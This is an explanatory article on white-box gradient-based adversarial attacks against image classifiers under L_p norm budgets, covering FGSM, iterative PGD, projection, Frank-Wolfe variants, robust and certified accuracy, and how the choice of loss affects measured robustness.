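# White-box gradient-based adversarial attacks under L_p norm bounds

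## What does a white-box attack under a norm bound try to do?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err while still resembling a valid input to a person. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines the term in roughly this way. A white-box gradient-based attack makes such inputs. It starts from an ordinary input, uses the model's gradients to find small changes that push the model towards an error, and measures the size of the total change with a norm. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Researchers mainly use these attacks to evaluate models, by estimating how often a capable adversary could make them fail.

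### The classifier and its gradients

A classifier receives an image as a vector x of d numbers. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072 because each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class c. Carlini and Wagner (2016) write this score as Z(x)_c in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which yields positive numbers that add up to one and that people read as probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, both before and after softmax.

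A loss function L(x, y) condenses the output into a single number that is high when the model does badly on an input x of true class y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. In training, the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's weights shows how to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone and differentiates with respect to the input instead. The result, ∇ₓL(x, y), has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. For a small perturbation δ,

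L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(x, y),

so a δ that lines up with the gradient raises the loss much faster than random noise of the same size. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to compute it.

### What "white-box" grants the attacker

A claim that a model is robust needs a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. "White-box" describes the knowledge: the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and can at most send inputs and see the outputs.

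Few real adversaries have a company's model weights, but evaluators assume that the attacker does, partly because of Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in security engineering that a system should stay safe even when its design is public. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep some secrets, like a cryptographic key, provided that the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them through queries. Fresh randomness for every input qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to the outputs does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a lower minimum for a compelling threat model, which must grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access.

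Another reason is that a model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker, while the converse is false. In practice, the gap between the two kinds of attacker is smaller than this suggests because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, an attacker with only query access can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the result against the original. When a perturbation made on one model also succeeds against another, this is called transfer.

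### Norms, budgets and the ε-ball

The attacker's capability is a limit on the size of δ. For p ≥ 1 the L_p norm is

‖δ‖_p = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the L_p norm of δ is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is Euclidean length. As p goes to infinity, it approaches the largest absolute change, max |δᵢ|, which is the L-infinity norm. (Some work also uses L0, the number of altered pixels.) The perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed, and all inputs x + δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε form the ε-ball around x. Evaluators usually scale pixel values to [0, 1], and every entry of x + δ must stay in that range for the result to be a valid image. Older papers sometimes keep the 0 to 255 scale, where a budget of 8 equals 8/255 on the [0, 1] scale.

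Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. If an attacker changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 (about 0.031), the L2 norm of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The table compares this perturbation with two others.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 in every value | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| 2.3/255 in every value | 27.7 | 0.50 | 0.009 |
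| 0.5 in a single value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) ranks robust models publicly using the customary budgets for this dataset, 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. The first perturbation in the table just fits the L-infinity budget, but its L2 norm is more than three times the L2 budget. The last one fits the L2 budget, but its L-infinity norm is 16 times the L-infinity budget. Neither ball contains the other, so a model's score under one norm cannot substitute for its score under the other.

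Researchers choose these budgets so that the true class should stay the same throughout the ball; otherwise a changed prediction might be correct. The norms are not meant to capture human perception or the options of a real adversary. Carlini and colleagues call the L_p threat model "highly limited" but defend it, arguing that it is exact enough to test and that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

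### Two goals and two problems

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class (argmax_c Z(x + δ)_c ≠ y). A targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a chosen class t ≠ y (argmax_c Z(x + δ)_c = t), so every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Some security papers, such as *Wild Patterns* (2017), call these attacks error-generic and error-specific, respectively.

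Either goal can go with either of two optimisation problems. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the worst input in the ball:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

The targeted version minimises L(x + δ, t) under the same constraints. A minimum-norm attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest perturbation that works:

minimise ‖δ‖_p over δ, subject to argmax_c Z(x + δ)_c ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d,

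with "= t" in place of "≠ y" in the targeted case. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, write the misclassification condition as a margin: the score of class y minus the highest score of any other class has to fall below zero. The margin, unlike the predicted label, changes gradually with the input, and so has a useful gradient.

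Let r(x) be the exact solution of the untargeted minimum-norm problem, the distance from x to the nearest error. The ε-ball around x contains an error exactly when r(x) ≤ ε, so knowing r(x) settles the question for every budget. Pintor and colleagues prefer minimum-norm attacks for evaluation because one run gives the accuracy at any ε. Even a perfect fixed-budget search shows only whether there is an error within its own ε. Bisecting over budgets with such a search would approximate r(x), but it would take many runs.

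Real attacks solve neither problem exactly, because a neural network's loss is not convex in the input and a gradient method can stop at a local optimum. The two families also produce different examples. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) describe a trade-off in which a high-confidence error requires a larger perturbation, while the smallest perturbation produces a low-confidence error close to the decision boundary.

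### Where the attacks came from

Both problems appeared in 2013, in separate lines of work. Biggio, Corona and colleagues addressed the fixed-budget problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013). Earlier work on evasion had covered only linear and convex-inducing classifiers, but their method worked on any classifier with a differentiable decision function. It descended the gradient of that function and, whenever a step went beyond the allowed distance from the starting point, moved the point back to the boundary of the allowed region. Projected gradient descent, now the standard attack, has the same basic structure. Biggio and colleagues sought confident errors because a defender could undo a marginal one by slightly shifting the decision threshold.

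Biggio and colleagues first altered a handwritten "3" so that a linear classifier labelled it a "7", although the altered image looked only faintly like one. Their more serious test was against detectors that identify malicious PDF files from keyword counts, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine. An attacker who had no access to the model and trained a substitute on 100 samples did only slightly worse. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade, but Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions where the gradient was close to zero and the descent stalled. This was an early case of what researchers now call gradient masking. Evasion became much more frequent when they added a term that pulled the attack towards known legitimate files.

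Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the phrase "adversarial examples" and posed the targeted minimum-norm problem in L2: minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that the network assigns class t to x + δ and x + δ stays in [0, 1]^d. Since they could not solve this exactly, they minimised

c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d,

with box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that builds an estimate of curvature from recent gradients and respects upper and lower limits on each variable. The constant c sets the price of distance. If it is too high, the perturbation stays small and fails; if it is too low, the attack succeeds with a needlessly large change. A line search over c looks for the value that gives the closest success. For a convex loss this procedure would find the true minimum, and for a neural network it finds an approximation.

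The attack worked on every sample tried, in all the networks studied. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, a root-mean-square perturbation of about 0.06 per pixel (an L2 length of about 1.7 for these 784-pixel images) brought accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly.

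Szegedy and colleagues also measured transfer between two networks trained on separate halves of the data. At their original size, adversarial examples made for one network fooled the other only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for noise of similar strength. When the researchers enlarged both to a root-mean-square change of 0.1, the rates were 43% and 2.7%. In the same paper, they mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small network and got its ordinary test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay alone. This method is called adversarial training, and today it is usually used to make models resist attacks.

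### What an attack measures

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly at every point of the ε-ball. An evaluator who runs an attack a gets an estimate of it. Cinà and colleagues define the attack success rate as

ASR_a(ε) = (number of inputs with d_x ≤ ε) / (number of inputs),

where d_x is the size of the successful perturbation that the attack found for x. The measured robust accuracy is then 1 − ASR_a(ε). Inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack count as successes at distance zero, so at ε = 0 the measure equals ordinary accuracy. Plotted against ε, it forms the robustness curve.

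Evaluators differ in how they count inputs the model already misclassifies, so a reader has to check which convention they used. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 400 of those 900, robust accuracy is 50%. The attack's success rate is 50% if the evaluator includes all 1,000 images and counts the 100 already misclassified as successes, and 44% if the evaluator includes only the 900.

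Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value. A successful perturbation proves that the ball around an input contains an error, but after a failed attack, the ball may still contain an error that the attack missed. Testing more inputs does not fix this. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain that an ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, whereas the loss under any particular attack is biased downwards from the worst case. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of one defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 75% under its original evaluation to 0%. Even closely related attacks can give different results. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), projected gradient descent found errors for 3,148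 CIFAR-10 images, and a variant with an adaptive step size found errors for the same images and 194 more.

Computing the exact value by checking every image in the ball is infeasible. With a budget of 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 8-bit pixel values can take up to 17 levels, which gives as many as 17^3072 candidates, a number with about 3,780 digits. Reasoning about the network's structure helps, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of networks with ReLU units is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. A ReLU unit passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero, so it is in one of two states, and a naive check of n units may have to split into 2^n cases. Their solver avoided most of this splitting and handled networks with 300 ReLU units.

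Certified methods approach the true value from the other side. A verifier tries to prove, for a given input, that the ε-ball contains no error, and certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which it succeeds. Some inputs are robust although the verifier cannot prove it, so this share is a lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Papers on certified training now often report both a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracy alongside accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run one after another. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the accuracy that complete verification could certify. The gap between the bounds can be wide, especially for a model that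 was not trained for certification. Croce and colleagues judge the lower bounds to be looser in most cases, and rank models by the upper bounds alone.

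## How is a gradient turned into a perturbation inside the bound?

A fixed-budget attack must raise the loss without leaving the ε-ball. For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by about δ · g, where g is the gradient ∇ₓL(x, y). The δ that maximizes δ · g over the ball has an exact formula, which depends on the norm. The fastest attacks apply this formula once. Stronger ones apply it many times in small steps, computing a new gradient each time and moving the perturbation back whenever it leaves the ball.

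### The best single step under each norm

The linearised problem is to maximise δ · g subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

Under L-infinity, each entry of δ can change by up to ε independently of the others. Entry i contributes δᵢgᵢ, which is largest when δᵢ has the sign of gᵢ and the full size ε. The best step is therefore δ = ε sign(g), and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₁.

The product δ · g equals ‖δ‖₂‖g‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Under an L2 bound, it is largest when δ points along the gradient and has length ε, so the best step is δ = εg/‖g‖₂ and the gain is ε‖g‖₂.

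Under L1, the entries share a total of ε. Each unit of change in entry i adds |gᵢ| to the loss, so all of it should go to the entry with the largest |gᵢ|, for a gain of ε‖g‖∞. (Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a budget above 1 has to spill over into the next-largest entries.)

For the gradient (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the steps are:

| Norm | Best δ | Gain in the linearised loss |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
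| L2 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5 |
| L1 | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 |

L-infinity gives the largest gain because its ball of radius 0.1 contains the L2 and L1 balls of the same radius. The differences are much greater in high dimensions. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient had the same size, the L-infinity, L2 and L1 gains would be in the ratio 3,072 to 55 to 1.

The L2 formula can be checked on networks that are exactly linear. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small two-layer linear networks and derived the L2 perturbation that most increases the score of one class relative to another. The average cosine similarity between this perturbation and the one found by an iterative L2 attack was 0.97 for networks with 6 classes and 0.92 for networks with 90, compared with about zero for random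 directions. One likely reason it falls short of 1 is that the attack's loss depends on all the classes, while the formula considers only two.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed taking the whole L-infinity step at once:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient, and implementations then clip the perturbed input x′ to the valid pixel range. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) also tested the L2 form, x + εg/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to x. Another variant, which Wiyatno and colleagues list as the fast gradient value method, uses the raw gradient, so its step size depends on how steep the loss is.

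Goodfellow and colleagues offered FGSM partly as evidence that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Earlier researchers had attributed them to the networks' extreme non-linearity. For a single linear unit that computes w · x, with n weights of average magnitude m, the perturbation ε sign(w) raises the output by εmn. This increase grows with the number of inputs, although no single input changes by more than ε. On MNIST's 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, such a perturbation with ε = 0.25 shifts the output by 196m. If the weights are all about equal in magnitude, random changes of ±0.25 per pixel typically shift it by only 7m, because most of them cancel out.

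For logistic regression, the loss depends on the input only through such a sum, so FGSM finds the exact worst case in the L-infinity ball. FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error of a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues expected neural networks to behave similarly, since designers choose near-linear components like ReLU units to make training easier. At the same ε, FGSM made a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. In a test on one digit, the network's logits were visibly piecewise linear in ε.

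### Where the linear argument fails

A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM counterpart did not lie in the same region, and that the FGSM direction crossed more region boundaries than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result rules out the strict version, in which the network is a single linear function near the input, but not a looser version in which the slope changes little even as the path crosses many regions. In that case, the gradient at the start is still a useful guide.

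How useful it is depends on ε. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, at several values of ε on the 0 to 255 scale. The table shows the model's accuracy under attack with no defence. The rows come from separate experiments in which clean accuracy was between 77% and 78%.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
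| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The one-step attack towards the least likely class did worse at ε = 16 than at ε = 8. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because the larger ball contains the smaller one, so the attack must have missed some errors at ε = 16. A one-step attack can miss errors by stepping too far. Suppose, in one dimension, that the loss rises by t − 5t² after a distance t along the gradient direction. The slope at the start is 1, whatever the budget. A step of 0.1 reaches the peak, where the gain is 0.05, but after a step of 0.2 the loss is no higher than at the start.

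Under FGSM, error rose by only four percentage points when ε increased eightfold. In a companion paper, *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that accuracy under FGSM stayed roughly level up to ε = 32 and fell to almost zero only as ε approached 128, by which point people could not recognise the images either.

One-step attacks are even less reliable on models trained against them. After training on one-step examples, Inception v3 kept 73.9% accuracy against the one-step attack at ε = 16, but only 1.5% against the iterated version. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with FGSM, accuracy at ε = 8 was 88.7%, compared with 76.6% on clean images. They call this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to build its perturbation, and the model learns to infer the label from the simple pattern that results.

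### Many small steps

The natural remedy is to move a short distance, compute a new gradient and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this as the basic iterative method (BIM), which other papers also call I-FGSM. It starts at x₀ = x and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Clip{xₖ + α sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))},

where α is the step size. The clip applies both limits to each pixel value at once:

min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}}.

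"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" sets the step size α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. That is enough to reach the edge of the ball with moderate computation. In the ImageNet experiments with ε = 16, the error rate on 1,000 attacked images was 65% with FGSM, 78% with BIM, and 100%, after rounding, when the iterations aimed at the least likely class. The choice of objective therefore matters as well as the number of steps.

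Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised the iteration as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for constrained optimisation, applied to the negative of the loss. They started it from random points. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) describes the form for any L_p norm, which combines the steepest direction under the norm with a projection onto its ball. Line by line, the attack runs as follows:

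1. Draw a random δ from the ε-ball and clip x + δ to [0, 1].
2. Compute g = ∇ₓL(x + δ, y), and add α sign(g) to δ for L-infinity or αg/‖g‖₂ for L2.
3. If δ has left the ε-ball, project it back.
4. Clip x + δ to [0, 1] again, and return to line 2 until the steps run out.

The random start matters because the gradient at x can be misleading. Wiyatno and colleagues describe a one-step attack, R+FGSM, that first uses part of the budget, α, for a step with random signs and then takes an FGSM step of size ε − α. It succeeded more often than two steps of BIM on an adversarially trained Inception v3. A random step should not work better than a gradient step, so this suggests that the gradient at the clean image pointed the wrong way, a case of gradient masking.

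A random start also lets the evaluator run the attack several times and keep the worst result for each image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks benefit from restarts, particularly against models trained for robustness. In adversarial training, a random start also varies the training examples. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) calls this variety critically important, and adds that a uniform draw puts few pixels at the limits ±ε, where FGSM puts nearly all of them.

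The step size and the number of steps limit how far an attack can change each pixel. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, so a pixel whose perturbation starts at −0.3 cannot reach +0.3, which would take 60 steps.

### Projection and the pixel range

Projection onto the L-infinity ball clips each entry of δ to the interval [−ε, ε]. Projection onto the L2 ball leaves δ unchanged if its L2 length is at most ε, and otherwise shrinks it to εδ/‖δ‖₂. With ε = 0.1, the L-infinity projection turns the perturbation (0.12, −0.05) into (0.1, −0.05). The original perturbation has L2 length 0.13, so the L2 projection gives about (0.092, −0.038).

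Under an L-infinity bound, the perturbation limit and the pixel range each restrict every pixel separately to an interval, so clipping to one and then the other gives the exact nearest valid point. An L2 bound limits all the pixels jointly. Clipping to the pixel range after an L2 projection still gives a valid perturbation, since it can only shrink entries of δ, but the result is generally not the nearest valid point.

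Projecting a perturbation onto the L2 ball and then clipping pixels to their valid range does not always give the nearest perturbation that satisfies both constraints. For example, a two-pixel image x = (1, 0.5) has gradient (4, 3) and bound ε = 0.1, and its first pixel is already at its maximum. A step of length 0.15 along the gradient gives δ = (0.12, 0.09). The L2 projection shrinks this to (0.08, 0.06), and clipping then removes the first entry, which leaves (0, 0.06). The nearest perturbation that satisfies both constraints is (0, 0.09), because the second entry does not need to shrink once the first is removed.

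More iterations do not fully fix this. If the gradient stays the same and the step is repeated, the second entry stalls at about 0.082, although the best valid perturbation is (0, 0.1). With steps of 0.025 it stalls at about 0.098, so smaller steps reduce the shortfall but do not remove it. Clipping before the projection would solve this example but not all others. An exact projection divides the proposed δ by a common factor and then clips it, with the factor set so that the clipped vector just fits in the ball.

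### The Frank-Wolfe attack

The Frank-Wolfe algorithm needs no projection because it never leaves the allowed set. At each iteration it finds the allowed perturbation δ* that maximises g · δ, and then moves part of the way towards it:

δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γδ*, with γ between 0 and 1.

The ε-ball and the pixel range are both convex, so every point on the line between two allowed perturbations is also allowed.

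Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, describe an adaptive version, Auto-Frank-Wolfe, that works for any p > 1. It includes the pixel range in the linear problem, and the solution has a closed form. Each δ*ᵢ takes the sign of gᵢ and the size

min{uᵢ, (|gᵢ| / (pμ))^(1/(p−1))},

where uᵢ is the room that pixel i has left in that direction (1 − xᵢ if gᵢ is positive, xᵢ if it is negative). The constant μ scales the perturbation so that it uses the whole budget, where the pixels have room for it, and computing it takes on the order of d log d operations. In the two-pixel example above, u₁ is zero, so the formula gives δ* = (0, 0.1) immediately.

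According to Duhme and colleagues, earlier work on a Frank-Wolfe attack reported results only for L-infinity. They used the adaptive version to study norms between L1 and L2 on nine network architectures and four image datasets. For each norm, they tuned ε until accuracy fell to a third of its normal value, so their experiments compare the shapes of the perturbations, not the strength of the attacks. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between changing few pixels and changing them smoothly. The formula breaks down at p = 1, so they used p = 1.01 instead, since values closer to 1 were numerically unstable.

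### Is PGD close to the strongest first-order attack?

Mądry and colleagues used random restarts to test whether PGD tends to stop at poor local maxima. In 20 runs from random points around the same image, the loss rose steadily and soon levelled off at similar values. They then took five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each until the loss stopped rising, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

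The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. This led Mądry and colleagues to conjecture that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD does. If so, a model that withstands PGD would withstand every first-order attack. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist, but thought first-order methods would struggle to find them.

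The experiment is strong evidence that PGD is consistent on those five images. If one start in 33,000 led to a much higher loss, 100,000 starts would have had about a 95% chance of finding one. But in high dimensions, starts can easily miss a large region. A region half as wide as an MNIST ball along every axis fills only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the ball's volume. All the runs also used the same loss and update rule, so if the gradient were misleading throughout the ball, they would all fail and their final losses would still cluster.

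Their accuracy figures also show that restarts matter. The table gives the accuracy of their adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3. The network's clean accuracy was 98.8%.

| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

PGD raised the error rate from 6.8% to 10.7% with more steps and starts. This is compatible with tightly clustered losses, because a small difference in loss can determine whether an image near the decision boundary crosses it.

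Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD with a loss taken from Carlini and Wagner, which was slightly weaker than cross-entropy on both datasets. This supports the conjecture, although the optimiser was still PGD. The later 2026 study of floating-point certification, described earlier, provides evidence against it. In that study, a variant of PGD with an adaptive step size, also a first-order attack, found errors for about 6% more images than plain PGD did. The restart experiments therefore justify PGD as a strong default attack, but they do not show that a model that withstands one PGD configuration is safe from all the others.

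### What happens along the way

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD instead of only the end point, to test whether the path shows how robust a model is. He trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, once normally and twice adversarially, with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. He measured robust accuracy using 20-step L-infinity PGD with three restarts.

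| Training | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

To study the paths, he ran PGD once on each of 3,000 correctly classified images per model. He tracked the loss, the cosine similarity between successive gradients, and the first step at which the model misclassified the image.

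The loss levelled off before the 20th step in every case. The two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably indicate robustness, because the models' robust accuracies differ by 60 percentage points. But that gap is at ε = 0.2. He plotted the curves at ε = 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar losses.

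At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 (roughly 41 degrees) for the model trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 (roughly 79 degrees) for the one trained at ε = 0.2, although the two models are almost equally accurate at the budget tested. How much the gradient turns is therefore a poor indicator of robustness. For the model trained at ε = 0.2, the gradient turned almost a right angle after a single step of a quarter of the budget, so a one-step attack would have followed a direction that no longer matched the gradient.

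Durgule found that the number of steps before failure separated the models best. The ordinary model mostly failed at the first step, the model trained at ε = 0.1 failed at scattered times, and many images survived the whole attack on the model trained at ε = 0.2. The accuracy table suggests a smaller difference between the two adversarially trained models. Under attack at ε = 0.1, about 85% of the images that the ε = 0.1 model classifies correctly survive three restarts, compared with 89% for the ε = 0.2 model, so the scattered failures can involve only a small minority of images. The study covers only one small architecture and one dataset, and does not test whether a stronger attack would change the paths or the ranking.

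## What does the attack maximise, and what changes when it aims at a chosen class?

The predicted label has no useful gradient, so PGD maximises a smoother loss, usually cross-entropy. The common losses give similar results on most models, but on a few, changing only the loss lowers the measured robust accuracy by tens of percentage points.

### Three losses and their gradients

Let z_c be the logit of class c, p_c its softmax probability and y the true class. Cross-entropy is

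CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and its gradient with respect to the input is

∇CE = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ∇zᵢ = Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇z_y).

The second form holds because the probabilities add up to one. Each wrong class i contributes a direction that raises its logit relative to the true class's logit, weighted by its probability.

The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner used in their attack, keeps only the wrong class with the highest logit, r:

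CW = z_r − z_y, with gradient ∇CW = ∇z_r − ∇z_y.

The CW margin loss is positive exactly when the model errs. With ten classes, cross-entropy has no such threshold, because the model can be right or wrong when it gives the true class a probability of 0.3. With two classes, CE = log(1 + exp(CW)), so the two gradients point the same way and PGD takes the same steps with either loss, apart from numerical error. With more classes, the cross-entropy gradient combines the directions towards all the wrong classes, while the margin loss gradient uses only the direction towards the highest-scoring wrong class at each step.

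Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a third loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). With the logits sorted so that z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎ and so on, it is

DLR = −(z_y − z_r) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

This is the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so it needs at least three classes. It lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is right and is positive once it is wrong. Before the attack succeeds, the quotient rule gives

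∇DLR = [(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)∇z₍₂₎ − (z₍₂₎ − z₍₃₎)∇z₍₁₎ − (z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎)∇z₍₃₎] / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)².

Following this gradient raises the runner-up's logit and lowers those of the true class and the third-ranked class. Croce and Hein chose the denominator because it favours points where the top two logits are nearly equal and the third is well below them. But DLR can rise without the input getting closer to an error. For logits (20, 10, 0), with the true class first, DLR is −0.5. If the third logit falls to −20, DLR rises to −0.25, although the margin is still −10.

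### Large logits can make the gradient vanish

Adding a constant to all the logits, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change the predicted class. Cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR are all unchanged by adding a constant, since they depend only on differences between logits. Only DLR is also unchanged by rescaling. Rescaling multiplies the margin loss and its gradient by the same constant, which doesn't affect a PGD step that uses only the gradient's sign or direction. Cross-entropy is more sensitive because rescaling changes the softmax probabilities that weight its gradient.

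The table shows what happens to the logits (20, 10, 0) when they are multiplied by 20.

| | (20, 10, 0) | (400, 200, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the runner-up | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| The same in 32-bit arithmetic | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| Cross-entropy gradient in 32-bit arithmetic | small | exactly zero |
| Margin loss | −10 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that exp(−λ) underflows to zero in 32-bit arithmetic when λ exceeds 103.28. The gap of 200 far exceeds this threshold, so both wrong classes have a stored probability of 0, the true class has a stored probability of exactly 1, and every term of the cross-entropy gradient is zero. Because the sign of zero is zero, PGD does not change the image, and the evaluator counts it as robust. In 64-bit arithmetic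 the threshold is about 744, so the gradient would not be zero. In 16-bit arithmetic the threshold is 16.6.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 iterations of L-infinity PGD with cross-entropy at ε = 0.031 on 1,000 images, first with the original logits and then with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits, which doesn't change the model's predictions, was enough for the attack to find many more errors.

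The choice of loss made a large difference in their results on the full test set for this model, whose clean accuracy is 81.3%. Using cross-entropy, they ran PGD with and without momentum, at three step sizes each, and Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. All seven attacks left robust accuracy at 78.94%. Auto-PGD with the margin loss lowered it to about 40%.

A defender could produce this false robustness, on purpose or by accident, by multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a large number. A white-box attacker can undo this just as easily by dividing the logits back down.

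### How much the choice of loss matters

Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 published models trained for L-infinity robustness. The table gives the average robust accuracy, where lower means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step size ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

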